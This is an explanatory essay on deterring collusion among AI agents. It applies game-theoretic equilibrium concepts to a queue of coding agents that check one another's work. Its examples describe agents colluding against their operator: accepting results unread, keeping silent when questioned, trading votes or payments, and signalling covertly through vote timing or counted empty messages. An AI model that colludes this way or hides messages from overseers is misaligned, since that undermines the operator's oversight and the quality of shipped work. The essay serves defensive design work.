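# Deterring Collusion Among AI Agents in Asynchronous Systems

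## Collusion, message channels and uncertain timing

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. Software gives it a task, turns its output into actions such as running code or sending a message, and returns the results to it until the task ends. Agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect one another's actions or information. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) uses "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message in plain English, a structured call between programs, or a file that both agents can read and write.

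Agents with such links can act jointly against whoever deployed them. *Collusion* is joint action by some agents that benefits them or advances an aim they share, at the expense of the system's other members or its operator. A *coalition* is a set of agents that can coordinate their strategies and share what they know. An operator can watch for collusion, try to cut the agents off from one another, or deter collusion by arranging rules and payoffs so that a coalition gains nothing by acting together. Much of the theory of deterrence assumes that messages arrive on schedule, which fits poorly with agents whose running times vary from minutes to hours.

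Here, verbs such as "collude" and "gain" describe patterns of behaviour, with no claim about whether the agents have minds. Reid and colleagues explain "plan" similarly, saying that an agent plans if its output would look like planning had a person produced it.

### A queue of agents that check one another

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms and found that, as of mid-2026, few deliberately connected agents to one another. The main exception is coding tools, which launch worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel.

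Suppose an operator runs *n* such workers on a shared task queue. A worker takes a task, finishes it and puts the result back on the queue. Each of the other *n* − 1 workers then checks the result and votes to accept or reject it. If more than half of them accept it, the result ships and the worker who produced it earns credit. Workers don't vote on their own results, which follows the principle of separation of duties in human organisations, that whoever starts a consequential action should not also approve it.

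With seven workers, each result has six checkers and needs four accepting votes. An author with four accomplices can therefore get any result accepted, even one that nobody has read. Blocking takes only three workers, who can stop every result from outside their group by always voting to reject. Neither number is a safe threshold, because smaller coalitions can still profit whenever honest checkers make mistakes.

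### Wanted cooperation and collusion

The operator wants these workers to cooperate, as when a checker tells an author that the code fails on empty input and then accepts the repaired version. It is collusion if the checker instead accepts the code in return for a favourable vote on its own next result. Both exchanges consist of a message followed by an accepting vote, and they differ only in whether they serve the operator's purpose.

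Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation. They distinguish it from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together. In practice, it is hard to separate unwanted cooperation from legitimate cooperation. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, warn that penalizing all coordination would also suppress the legitimate kind.

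Older definitions of collusion, written with cartels in mind, tend to include secrecy, intent or a breach of some rule. Hammond and colleagues relax these requirements for AI because intent is hard to ascribe to a simple trading algorithm and existing law may not cover what such systems do. They also drop the assumption that the colluders are rivals. Firms in a price cartel would otherwise compete, but workers on a queue may have no rivalry to overcome, because all of them score better when more results pass. Schemes that set coalition members against one another are probably less effective in that case.

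Economists call collusion *explicit* when the parties communicate about it and *tacit* when each only observes the others and adapts. The usual example of tacit collusion is German petrol stations, which widely adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers. Reid and colleagues put the rise at roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers, and note that the algorithms had no explicit channel of communication. Two checkers could also collude tacitly if each learns from past votes that the other responds to leniency with leniency.

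The distinction may not hold for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that two decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through a message. Workers that run the same model share such a cause, and may all let the same flaw pass without communicating. Whether this is collusion depends partly on the definition. It would not be under the definition in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), which requires communication but counts one agent's observation of another's past actions as communication.

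### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory provides terms for describing when agents gain from colluding. A *player* is anyone whose choices affect the outcome, so each worker on the queue is a player. A *utility*, or payoff, is a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. A *strategy* is a plan that specifies what the player does in every possible situation, given what it has seen so far. The plan may include random choices. A *strategy profile* lists one strategy for each player. The profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can raise its expected utility by switching strategy while all the others keep theirs.

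In this example, two workers, A and B, have been accepting each other's results without reading them. The operator asks each one separately whether the other's checks were genuine. The payoffs below are those *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives for the prisoner's dilemma, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B keeps quiet | B reports A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps quiet** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
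| **A reports B** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B keeps quiet, A gets 5 by reporting and 3 by keeping quiet. If B reports, A gets −3 by reporting and −5 by keeping quiet. Reporting is better for A either way, and by symmetry for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to report. Textbooks label keeping quiet "cooperate" from the prisoners' point of view, but the good outcome for the operator is that both report.

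A Nash equilibrium rules out profitable deviations by one player, but not by two acting together. In the same table, when both workers report, neither gains by going quiet alone, but if both go quiet, each one's payoff rises from −3 to 3. A stricter condition, *k-resilience*, requires that no coalition of up to *k* players can gain by deviating together.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, defines collusion for games in which players act repeatedly and see only part of what is going on. As Rose and colleagues restate it, the definition compares an alternative profile π′ with a baseline profile π, given a set of at least two colluders and a separate, non-empty set of victims. The profile π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π if every colluder has higher utility under π′ than under π and every victim has lower utility. It is *strongly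 collusive* if, in addition, both profiles are Nash equilibria. On the queue, the baseline would be honest checking. If the operator counts as a player and a victim, the pact of silence in the table is weakly collusive relative to mutual reporting, but not strongly collusive, because each member would do better by breaking it.

Rose and colleagues reject this definition for language-model agents. They argue that it is unclear whether such models have coherent utilities. The harm may also fall on someone outside the game, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026. They prefer to have an outside party, such as the platform operator, label actions as harmful or not, and to call it collusion when agents who have communicated all take the harmful action. Their definition seems better for monitoring but is less useful for deterrence, because an operator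 who wants to remove the benefit of collusion has to define what counts as a benefit to the agents. A fine deters only an agent that changes its behaviour in response to fines, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does.

### Honest, rational and unpredictable agents

The theory of deterrence in such systems draws on game theory and computer science. Game theorists had studied equilibria that withstand coalitions since Robert Aumann's work in 1959, and computer scientists had studied networks with faulty or hostile members since about 1980. According to Halpern, researchers in the two fields worked on closely related problems for over twenty years without interacting, until he, Abraham, Dolev and Gonen combined the two fields in 2006.

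The combination sorts participants into three groups. *Honest* agents follow the protocol, which on the queue means running the tests and voting on what they find. *Rational* agents have known utilities and depart from the protocol exactly when doing so increases their utility. *Malicious* agents may do anything. In the standard notation, *k* is the largest number of rational agents who might form a coalition, *t* is the largest number of malicious agents, and *n* is the total number of agents.

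"Malicious" is a slightly misleading word. In *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018) suggest treating these players as rational, with utilities the designer does not know. Halpern's example is the file-sharing network Gnutella, where sharing had drawbacks and no obvious reward. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, yet the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Those hosts look irrational only if one assumes the wrong utilities. On the queue, the malicious group includes an agent that misread its instructions, one hijacked by planted text, and one whose training left it with a preference nobody anticipated. An operator of language-model agents will often be unsure whether a worker belongs to the rational or the malicious group, which makes *k* and *t* harder to choose.

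### When messages arrive

In a *synchronous* system, communication runs in rounds, and every message sent in one round arrives by the next. In a *partially synchronous* system, message delay has a bound, but either the bound is unknown or it holds only after some unknown time. In an *asynchronous* system, every message eventually arrives, but no bound on its delay is known. Abraham and colleagues add the condition that every player still in the game eventually gets another turn.

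Synchronous and asynchronous systems differ in what an operator can infer from a missing vote. Suppose five of six checkers have voted, three to accept and two to reject, so the last vote decides. In a synchronous system, the operator knows when the round ends that the sixth checker did not vote. In an asynchronous system, the operator cannot tell whether that checker is honest but slow, has crashed, or is withholding its vote. Waiting for every vote lets one silent checker stall the queue forever, but going ahead without waiting will sometimes leave out an honest vote. Colluders can also exploit delay. Halpern observes in a 2022 conference abstract that, without fixed rounds, an agent can wait for another's message and base its action on what it receives. A checker can therefore hold its vote until it has seen how the others voted.

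Halpern classifies markets and the internet as asynchronous, and notes that blockchain implementations assume partial synchrony. A queue of AI agents is closer to asynchronous. How long a check takes depends on how many steps the model takes and how busy the machines are, and the operator cannot prove an upper limit. If it imposes a deadline, it will treat some slow honest workers as absent. The asynchronous model is therefore the cautious choice, because a guarantee that holds under every pattern of delays also holds when messages are prompt. The model still assumes that honest workers' votes eventually arrive. If a worker crashes and nobody restarts its job, its vote never arrives, and the analysis has to count that worker among the *t*.

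Uncertain timing also makes equilibrium harder to define. An expected payoff requires a probability for each uncertain event, and nobody has trustworthy probabilities for message delays. The usual solution is to assume that a *scheduler* picks the delays, and to require the protocol to work whatever delays it picks.

### Who can read a message and who sent it

A *private* channel connects two agents, and nobody else can read its messages. A *broadcast* channel delivers the same message to everyone. A channel is *authenticated* if the receiver can be certain who sent a message. Abraham and colleagues assume a private, authenticated channel between every pair of players.

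Over private channels, a worker can tell one colleague that it accepted a result and another that it rejected it, and neither will notice unless they compare messages. Broadcast rules out this kind of lie because every worker receives the same message. A shared log that all workers read and nobody can edit afterwards works roughly as a broadcast channel. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Halpern lists the availability of broadcast among the conditions that determine whether agents can do without a trusted coordinator.

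Without authentication, one worker could vote several times under different names. Even with authentication, *n* may overstate the number of independent judgments, because any number of workers can be copies made from one specification, and those copies share the same flaws.

Real agents can also communicate through channels that their designers did not intend. Reid and colleagues mention signals hidden in word choice, the size of a bid or the timing of an action, and a worker could encode a message in how long it takes to vote. Abraham and colleagues assume that deviating players can message one another freely, even in games where honest players communicate only with a trusted mediator. Guarantees proved under this assumption do not depend on preventing colluding players from communicating.

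### Deterrence, prevention and detection

*Prevention* makes collusion impossible, or at least harder. Workers who can exchange only fixed forms have fewer ways to make a deal. *Detection* means noticing collusion from message logs or suspicious voting patterns. *Deterrence* leaves collusion possible but makes it unprofitable. Practical guidance tends to mix these categories. Reid and colleagues, for example, divide controls into those that act before a failure and those that act once it is under way, and they classify reputation systems as prevention, although these work mainly by deterrence.

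Deterrence often depends on detection. Idowu and colleagues describe sanctions as penalties that push the expected payoff from collusion below the payoff from compliance. Suppose a colluder is detected with probability *p*, and ends up *g* better off than with honest work if undetected and *F* worse off if detected. Collusion is then worse than honest work on average when *pF* > (1 − *p*)*g*. With *g* = 2 and *p* = 0.1, *F* must exceed 18. Penalties that large are hard to impose on software. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability do not apply to agents with transient identities. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer can slightly alter a sanctioned model and redeploy it under a new name.

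Other deterrents do not depend on detecting collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite the sealed-bid auction, in which a cartel member can undercut its partners without being noticed immediately, so none of them can rely on the agreement. Secret votes would do something similar on the queue, because a worker that has bought an accepting vote cannot check whether it got one. Both measures, like questioning A and B separately, leave the joint gain from collusion in place but make it tempting to betray the pact. That is enough against partners who cannot bind one another. If they can make enforceable promises, or run the same model and reliably make the same choices, the operator has to remove the joint gain.

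## Equilibria that no coalition gains by leaving

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating alone, but several may gain by deviating together. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (Geffner and Halpern, 2023) gives a small example. Each of *n* players chooses 0 or 1. If at least *n* − 1 of them choose 0, everyone gets 0. If two or more choose 1, those players get 1 each and everyone else gets −1. On the queue, 0 could stand for checking a result properly and 1 for accepting it unread, so that workers who accept each other's results unread benefit.

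Suppose everyone plays 0. A player who alone switches to 1 still gets 0, because the other *n* − 1 players play 0. Nobody gains by switching alone, so "all play 0" is a Nash equilibrium. But two players who switch together get 1 each, at the expense of all the others.

"All play 1" is also an equilibrium, and a much more stable one. Everyone gets 1, the highest payoff in the game, so no coalition of any size can gain by leaving. On the queue, this profile means that every agent rubber-stamps, so resistance to coalitions is not a good sign in itself. The operator needs a profile in which agents check honestly and which also resists coalitions. The definitions below cover only the second requirement.

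Let σ be the intended strategy profile and uᵢ(σ) player *i*'s expected payoff when everyone follows it. Let uᵢ(σ; K→τ) be player *i*'s payoff when the members of coalition K switch to the joint strategy τ and everyone else stays with σ.

### Strong equilibrium

Robert Aumann proposed the first such definition in 1959, and Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, restates it. A profile σ is a *strong equilibrium* if there is no coalition K and no joint strategy τ such that

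uᵢ(σ; K→τ) > uᵢ(σ) for every *i* in K.

K can include anywhere from one player to all of them. The definition rules out every joint deviation that makes all the deviators better off while the other players keep their strategies. It allows a deviation that leaves even one deviator no better off, and it does not limit how much deviators can harm outsiders. In the 0/1 game, "all play 1" meets the definition and "all play 0" does not.

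Aumann wanted to describe the steady state of a game that the same players repeat many times. He called a profile *acceptable* if, for every coalition, the players outside it can prevent its members from all getting more than the profile gives them. He proved that the payoffs of a game's acceptable profiles are exactly those of the strong equilibria when the game is repeated infinitely and players care about their average payoff.

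The theorem implies that the previous section's argument for questioning the two workers separately about each other's checks does not carry over to endless repetition. If both keep quiet, each gets 3. If one reports, the other can respond by reporting as well, which holds the first to −3. They also can't both get more than 3. Mutual silence is therefore acceptable, and the endlessly repeated game has a strong equilibrium in which both workers average 3.

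### Deviations that would themselves fall apart

The workers' game has no strong equilibrium in a single round. A coalition can have one member, so every strong equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium. The only candidate is mutual reporting, but both workers do better if neither reports.

Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, consider this condition too strict. Mutual reporting fails it only because the workers could agree to stay quiet, and that pact would not hold, since each worker would rather report if the other stayed quiet. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, had already proposed a weaker condition for players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Such players can rely only on agreements that are *self-enforcing*, meaning that nobody wants to break them.

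The definition of a self-enforcing deviation is recursive, starting with one player and working up:

- Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing.
- A joint deviation by a larger coalition K is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside K has a further self-enforcing deviation that would make all of that group better off still.
- A profile is a *coalition-proof equilibrium* if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members.

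Mutual reporting passes because the pair's deviation to silence is not self-enforcing, so it doesn't count. "All play 0" still fails because two players can switch to 1 and get 1 each. Either one who goes back to 0 gets 0, so neither wants to leave and their deviation is self-enforcing.

Coalition-proofness does not rule out joint deviations that some members would abandon. It accounts only for further deviations by groups within the original coalition, so it does not cover a member who betrays its partners by teaming up with an outsider.

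The restriction to self-enforcing deviations is reasonable when promises aren't binding, but it is too lenient if agents can bind themselves. Suppose each of the two workers gives a deposit worth 4 to a program that keeps it if that worker reports. Reporting on a silent partner now pays 5 − 4 = 1, less than the 3 for staying quiet, so the pact to stay quiet holds. An analyst who knew about the deposits could find the problem by adding them to the game, but one who tested only the original table would certify mutual reporting as coalition-proof and wrongly predict that the workers will report. Copies of one model that reliably make the same choice can keep the pact without deposits.

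An operator who can't rule out such arrangements should count every joint deviation that pays, whether or not it looks stable.

### Coalitions of limited size

Counting every joint deviation leads back to Aumann's test, which few games pass when the coalition can include everyone. The usual compromise is to limit its size. A profile σ is *k-resilient* if, for every coalition K of at most *k* players and every joint strategy τ,

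uᵢ(σ; K→τ) ≤ uᵢ(σ) for at least one *i* in K.

A *k*-resilient equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium when *k* = 1 and Aumann's strong equilibrium when *k* = *n*. "All play 0" is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient. The definition does not rule out deviations by a coalition of *k* + 1, or deviations that fail to benefit some member. The stricter *k*-resilient sequential equilibrium requires the same resilience even after someone has already deviated from the profile.

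Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, defend the limit *k* on coalition size by arguing that large coalitions are hard to coordinate, and add that the right *k* may depend on the payoffs. That defence is weaker on networks where one party can hold several identities, because that party can easily coordinate them. Geffner and Halpern give this possibility of multiple identities as one reason for studying coalitions.

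A model in Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), *Resilient Information Aggregation*, shows how much *k* matters. A platform collects reports from *n* informed senders and recommends one of two actions. If *k* is less than *n*/2, the platform can follow the majority report regardless of what the senders want, because no coalition of *k* senders can change it.

This fails when a coalition can include half the senders. Arieli and colleagues give an example with four senders and coalitions of two, which translates easily to the queue. Four checkers know whether a result is flawed or sound, and the platform decides whether to ship it or hold it back. Checkers 2, 3 and 4 want flawed results shipped, and checkers 1, 2 and 3 want sound results held back. Suppose 1 and 2 report "flawed" while 3 and 4 report "sound". The platform cannot tell whether the result is flawed and 3 and 4 are lying, or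 it is sound and 1 and 2 are lying.

Let *h* be the probability that the platform holds the result back after this split report. Checkers 3 and 4 want the result shipped, so they gain by lying about a flawed result unless *h* is at least as high as the probability of holding after four reports of "flawed". Checkers 1 and 2 want it held, so they gain by lying about a sound result unless *h* is no higher than the probability of holding after four reports of "sound". To meet both conditions, the platform must hold back sound results at least as often as flawed ones, which is useless to the operator. A fifth checker solves the problem, because three honest reports always outvote two false ones.

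### What talking adds

An early version of k-resilience assumed that coalition members agree on a joint strategy beforehand and then act without further contact. Abraham and colleagues show that this assumption leaves out some deviations.

In their example, players 1 and 2 each hold a secret random bit. Players 3 and 4 can each guess player 1's bit, which pays 5 if right and −5 if wrong, or pass and get 1. Players 1 and 2 receive whatever player 3 gets if player 2's bit is 0, and whatever player 4 gets if it is 1. If players 3 and 4 both pass, all four players get 1. A blind guess pays 0 on average, so without communication no coalition of three does better than passing.

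One message changes that. If player 1 tells player 3 its bit, player 3 guesses correctly and gets 5. Players 1 and 2 get 5 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 3. (The paper has 2.5 here, which doesn't match its own payoffs, but the conclusion is the same.)

In a second version of the game, the coalition needs two messages to gain. Players 1 and 2 now get −5 if the wrong player guesses, and player 2's bit determines whether that is player 3 or player 4. If player 1 only tells player 3 its own bit, players 1 and 2 average 0, which is worse than passing. If player 2 first tells player 1 its bit, and player 1 contacts player 3 only when player 2's bit is 0, all three average 3. A profile can therefore be stable against a coalition that exchanges one round of messages but not against one that exchanges two.

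Communication can help players even when none of them has private information. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for one. If both enter, each loses 2. If only one enters, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither enters, both get 0. In one Nash equilibrium, each firm tosses a coin to decide, and each loses 1/2 on average. Suppose the firms first make non-binding announcements of their intentions, each announcing entry with probability 3/4. If the announcements differ, both firms do what they announced. Otherwise, each tosses a coin. The average loss falls to 5/16 because the firms never both enter when their announcements differ.

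Abraham and colleagues call a strategy profile *k*-resilient only if no coalition of at most *k* agents can gain by deviating, even when its members can privately exchange any messages they like.

### Side payments and hijacked members

Suppose A and B can deviate together in a way that raises A's payoff by 3 and lowers B's by 1. An equilibrium can still be k-resilient when this deviation exists, because B loses. But if A pays B any amount between 1 and 3 units, both gain. With a payment of 2, each ends up 1 better off.

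Abraham and colleagues prefer a definition that doesn't depend on every member agreeing. A profile σ is *strongly k-resilient* if, for every coalition K of at most *k* players and every joint strategy τ,

uᵢ(σ; K→τ) ≤ uᵢ(σ) for every *i* in K.

The only change is from "at least one" to "every". No member may gain from a joint deviation, even at its partners' expense, so the deviation worth +3 and −1 is enough to disqualify a profile. (The names are confusing. Aumann's "strong" equilibrium is the plain version with *k* = *n*, and it would let this deviation through.)

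Abraham and colleagues give several reasons for the strong version, including side payments, threats, and a player who hijacks other nodes on a network and makes them work for it. They concede that one could instead include payments and threats in the game's payoffs and use the plain definition. In practice, that means anticipating every kind of payment, and agents on a queue have several available, including credit, computing time and favourable votes.

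Strong resilience is a stricter condition than side payments require. If a deviation is worth +1 to A and −10 to B, no transfer between them can make both better off. When members can refuse to deviate and can pay one another, a deviation can benefit all of them only if it raises the coalition's total payoff. The condition is therefore that, for every coalition K of at most *k* players and every deviation τ, the sum of uᵢ(σ; K→τ) over K is no greater than the sum of uᵢ(σ) over K.

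| Change for A and B | Plain k-resilience | Total payoff | Strong k-resilience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2 and +1 | rules it out | rules it out | rules it out |
| +3 and −1 | lets it through | rules it out | rules it out |
| +1 and −10 | lets it through | lets it through | rules it out |

Strong k-resilience implies the total-payoff condition, since the sum can't rise if no member gains. The total-payoff condition in turn implies plain k-resilience, since the sum must rise if every member gains. The total-payoff condition looks like the natural choice for agents that can trade, but there is less theory for it. Arieli and colleagues characterise which outcomes a platform can achieve under plain and strong resilience, and leave open whether their methods extend to a condition on the sum of utilities. The condition also requires a common currency in which a unit is worth as much to the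 agent who receives it as to the one who gives it up. If A values credit and B values finishing quickly, the sum of their payoffs doesn't mean much. In that case strong k-resilience is the safer requirement, though it is stricter than necessary.

Banning transfers does not remove the problem, because agents can take turns instead. In an example from Aumann, two players can reach payoffs of (6, 0) or (0, 6), and the best they can do otherwise is (2, 1). By alternating between the first two, they average 3 each without any payment. Similarly, if A and B swap roles on every other task, the deviation worth +3 and −1 earns each of them 2 over two tasks. They can also toss a shared coin to assign the roles on a single task, which is worth +1 to each on average. Plain k-resilience already rules out the coin toss, because it is defined by expected payoffs. It therefore fails to rule out the +3 and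 −1 deviation only when the roles are fixed, for instance because only A's results are ever bad enough to need a corrupt vote.

### Members who want something else

All of these conditions protect the profile against agents who are after a higher payoff. They offer nothing to honest agents whose partners behave badly for some other reason. A profile σ is *t-immune* if, for every set T of at most *t* players and every joint strategy ρ,

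uᵢ(σ; T→ρ) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every *i* outside T.

This condition rules out any behaviour by *t* players that hurts the other players and allows all other behaviour, regardless of the deviators' own payoffs.

Neither resilience nor immunity implies the other. Suppose a result ships only if all six checkers accept it, and every worker earns credit when it ships. If everyone checks honestly and the result is sound, all get the maximum, so no coalition can do better. But if one checker stays silent, nobody earns credit, so the profile isn't even 1-immune. Under the original rule, which requires four accepting votes out of six, two silent or hostile checkers can't stop a sound result as long as the other four make no mistakes. Mutual reporting by A and B is 1-immune, since a worker who reports gets 5 if the other goes quiet and −3 otherwise, but it is not 2-resilient.

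A profile can also pass both tests separately but fail when the two kinds of deviation occur together. "All play 0" is 1-resilient, and it is 1-immune because a lone player who chooses 1 changes nobody's payoff. But if one malicious player, who may have no interest in the payoffs, chooses 1, any rational player can then raise its own payoff from 0 to 1 by also choosing 1.

*(k,t)-robustness* covers this case. A profile σ is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and if, for every set T of at most *t* players, every coalition K of at most *k* others, and all joint strategies ρ and τ,

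uᵢ(σ; T→ρ, K→τ) ≤ uᵢ(σ; T→ρ) for at least one *i* in K.

The profile must remain k-resilient whatever the *t* players do, even if they help the coalition and share information with it. The baseline is what K's members would get by staying honest given T's behaviour, not what they would get if everyone were honest. Replacing "at least one" with "every" gives strong (k,t)-robustness. A (1,0)-robust profile is a Nash equilibrium, and a (k,0)-robust one is k-resilient. "All play 0" is (1,0)-robust but not (1,1)-robust.

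Unfortunately, "all play 1" is far more robust. With seven players, whatever five of them do, the other two still get a payoff of 1 each by playing 1. If the payoffs really were those of the 0/1 game, an operator who tried to break up universal rubber-stamping by making five of the seven agents incorruptible checkers would give the remaining two no reason to change, and would have to change the payoffs instead.

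### Small gains

Protocols sometimes can't meet the exact conditions. One that uses cryptography, for example, may have a tiny chance of failure that a coalition can exploit. The approximate definitions allow for this with a tolerance ε. A profile is *ε-k-resilient* if no coalition of at most *k* players can deviate so that every member gains more than ε, and *strongly ε-k-resilient* if no such coalition can deviate so that even one member does. It is *ε-t-immune* if *t* players can't reduce anyone else's payoff by more than ε. An *ε-(k,t)-robust* profile combines resilience and immunity, but its definition varies between papers. In their paper on lower bounds, Abraham and colleagues relax resilience but keep immunity exact, while in the asynchronous paper Abraham and colleagues relax both and require gains and losses to be strictly less than ε.

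These versions allow small gains, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often the opportunity arises. A coalition that gains 0.01 per task gains 100 over 10,000 tasks. An ε-equilibrium deters agents only if organising the deviation reduces their payoff by more than ε, or if they ignore differences that small. An operator relying on one should therefore set ε for the whole deployment and derive the tolerance per task from that.

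In an asynchronous system, each of these conditions has to hold for every strategy the scheduler might use.

### When no such equilibrium exists

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but it may have no equilibrium that also resists deviations by coalitions of two or more. The single-round game between A and B, for example, has no 2-resilient equilibrium. It does have a coalition-proof equilibrium, which meets a weaker requirement, but some games have neither.

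Moreno and Wooders use a three-player version of matching pennies to show that a game may have no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. Each player chooses heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, players 1 and 2 choose the same side and player 3 chooses the other, so players 1 and 2 each lose a penny. If they switch sides together, they each win one. In the third equilibrium, all three toss fair coins, and players 1 and 2 each lose half a penny on average. If they both choose heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and break even on average. In each case, neither of them can then do better by changing their choice alone, so the joint deviation is self-enforcing and the equilibrium is not coalition-proof.

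The game does have a stable outcome if players 1 and 2 can share a coin toss and hide the result from player 3, who tosses a separate coin. Each player then gets an average payoff of 0, and no coalition can improve on that. Shared randomness can therefore create stability as well as destroy it. But Moreno and Wooders also find games that have no coalition-proof equilibrium even when players can correlate their choices.

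They do give a sufficient condition. If repeatedly deleting every strategy that is strictly worse than some alternative, whatever the others do, leaves a single profile, that profile is coalition-proof. The game between A and B meets this condition because silence is always worse than reporting. So an operator who makes honest checking the best choice for each worker, regardless of what the others do, also gets coalition-proofness. The operator does not get 2-resilience, because in the same game A and B would both gain if they could bind themselves to silence.

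When a majority can always vote itself a larger share, no equilibrium can resist a majority coalition. Suppose seven workers decide how to split a fixed pot of credit, and any split with four votes takes effect. Under any split, the four workers with the smallest shares hold at most four-sevenths of the pot, so they can vote to divide all of it among themselves and each get more. The game therefore has no 4-resilient equilibrium, and the operator can fix this only by no longer letting the workers set their own rewards.

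An operator can always obtain a resilient equilibrium because, unlike the game theorist, it chooses the game, and it can choose one that ignores the agents altogether. Arieli and colleagues note that existence is trivial in their model because senders have nothing to manipulate when the platform recommends the same action every time. The hard part is finding a resilient equilibrium that uses what the agents know.

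### A stability result for language models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* that coalitions of language-model agents were stable in 73.2% of cases when a prompt walked the agents through the benefits and drawbacks of each group, compared with 41.8% with a plain prompt. The six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, sorted themselves into teams to answer questions, so these results are not evidence about resistance to collusion.

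"Stable" here means Nash-stable, so no single agent would rather move to another team on its own. Two agents who would each rather stay than move alone may still both gain by leaving together to form a new team. Guo and colleagues define core stability to rule out such group moves, and note that in general neither kind of stability implies the other. Their theorems and the 73.2% figure concern only individual moves. The models also date from 2024, and the analysis assumes that agents report their preferences truthfully.

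## Message timing treated as an opponent

To model message delays, an operator could log how long each worker takes to check a result, fit a probability distribution to the times, and apply the equilibrium conditions above unchanged. Abraham and colleagues accept that this would work for anyone willing to trust the distribution, but they call this kind of uncertainty notoriously difficult to quantify. On the queue, last month's log reflects last month's tasks and load. Workers can also change the delays themselves, for example when a colluder slows a colleague down by sending long questions, so delays measured while everyone was honest are a poor guide to delays during an attack.

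The alternative is to let a scheduler pick the delays. This approach comes from the analysis of algorithms, and Halpern and Tuttle (1993) discuss it in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*. The scheduler controls only the timing, so coin tosses keep their probabilities. Once the scheduler's strategy is fixed, the result is an ordinary game with ordinary expected payoffs.

### How the game runs

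Abraham and colleagues start from an underlying game, such as the vote on a result, in which each player makes one move and the moves determine the payoffs. They then let the players exchange messages before moving. Play goes as follows:

1. The scheduler picks a player, and picks which of the messages on their way to that player arrive now.
2. The player reads them, does any computation it wants, and sends any messages it wants. It may also make its move in the underlying game.
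3. The player ends its turn, and the scheduler picks again.

The scheduler only has to deliver messages and give agents turns eventually, with no fixed limit on the delay. It may give one checker forty turns before another gets its first, or deliver an author's second message before the first.

A player sees only its own turns, its own computations, and the messages it has sent and received. It doesn't know how many turns anyone else has had. A checker that gets three turns in a row with no new messages can't conclude that the other players have stopped sending them, because they may not have had a turn yet.

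The scheduler sees more of the traffic but less of the content. In the version that Geffner and Halpern (2019) set out in *Security in Asynchronous Interactive Systems*, it sees the full record of events with the text of the messages removed. It might know that worker 3's second message to worker 5 has arrived, but not what was in it. (Abraham and colleagues aren't quite consistent on this. Their formal definition gives the scheduler complete information, but a later argument assumes that it cannot read messages.)

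### Equilibrium under every pattern of delays

A profile σ is an *ex post equilibrium* if it is an equilibrium no matter what strategy the scheduler uses. Let uᵢ(σ; e) be player *i*'s expected payoff when everyone follows σ and the scheduler uses strategy *e*. The condition is

uᵢ(σ; i→τ, e) ≤ uᵢ(σ; e) for every player *i*, every strategy τ and every scheduler *e*.

The same *e* appears on both sides, so the condition compares deviating with staying honest under one pattern of delays at a time. In effect, it allows for a deviator who knows in advance how the scheduler will behave. The coalition conditions have the same requirement.

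The ex post test is much stricter than averaging over delays. Suppose a trick on the queue raises a worker's payoff by 10 if one particular checker is slow and lowers it by 1 otherwise, and that checker is slow 1% of the time. On average the trick loses about 0.9, so a worker who can't predict the delays would not try it. The profile still fails the ex post test, because the trick gains 10 under a scheduler that always delays that checker. This strictness seems justified if the worker can slow the checker down itself, since the 1% is then a poor guide to how often the checker is slow when the worker uses the trick. Abraham and colleagues consider ex post equilibrium arguably the closest analogue to Nash equilibrium in an asynchronous setting. They also show by example that it is often attainable when there is a *mediator*, a trusted party that receives the players' messages and tells each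 of them what to do.

### How a coalition and the scheduler can share information

Abraham and colleagues prove that the analyst has to treat the scheduler and a coalition as one adversary, even though the scheduler can't read what the coalition writes. A robust profile must withstand every scheduler, including those that exchange hints with the coalition.

A player can send hints to the scheduler by numbering the possible messages, which are assumed to be finite in number, as m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on. Immediately after sending message mⱼ, the player sends itself *j* empty messages. The scheduler cannot open any of them, but it can count them to learn which message the player sent.

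The scheduler can also use empty messages to pass hints to a coalition member. Suppose there are seven workers, numbered 1 to 7, and the mediator is number 0. The member sends itself 8 × 8 = 64 empty messages at the start. If the first real message in the system goes from worker 3 to worker 5, the scheduler delivers 8 × 3 + 5 = 29 of the 64. The member divides 29 by 8 and gets 3 with remainder 5, which identifies the sender and recipient. It then sends itself another 64 empty messages so that the scheduler can report the next real message. With *n* players, each batch contains (*n* + 1)² empty messages, enough for every pair of sender and recipient.

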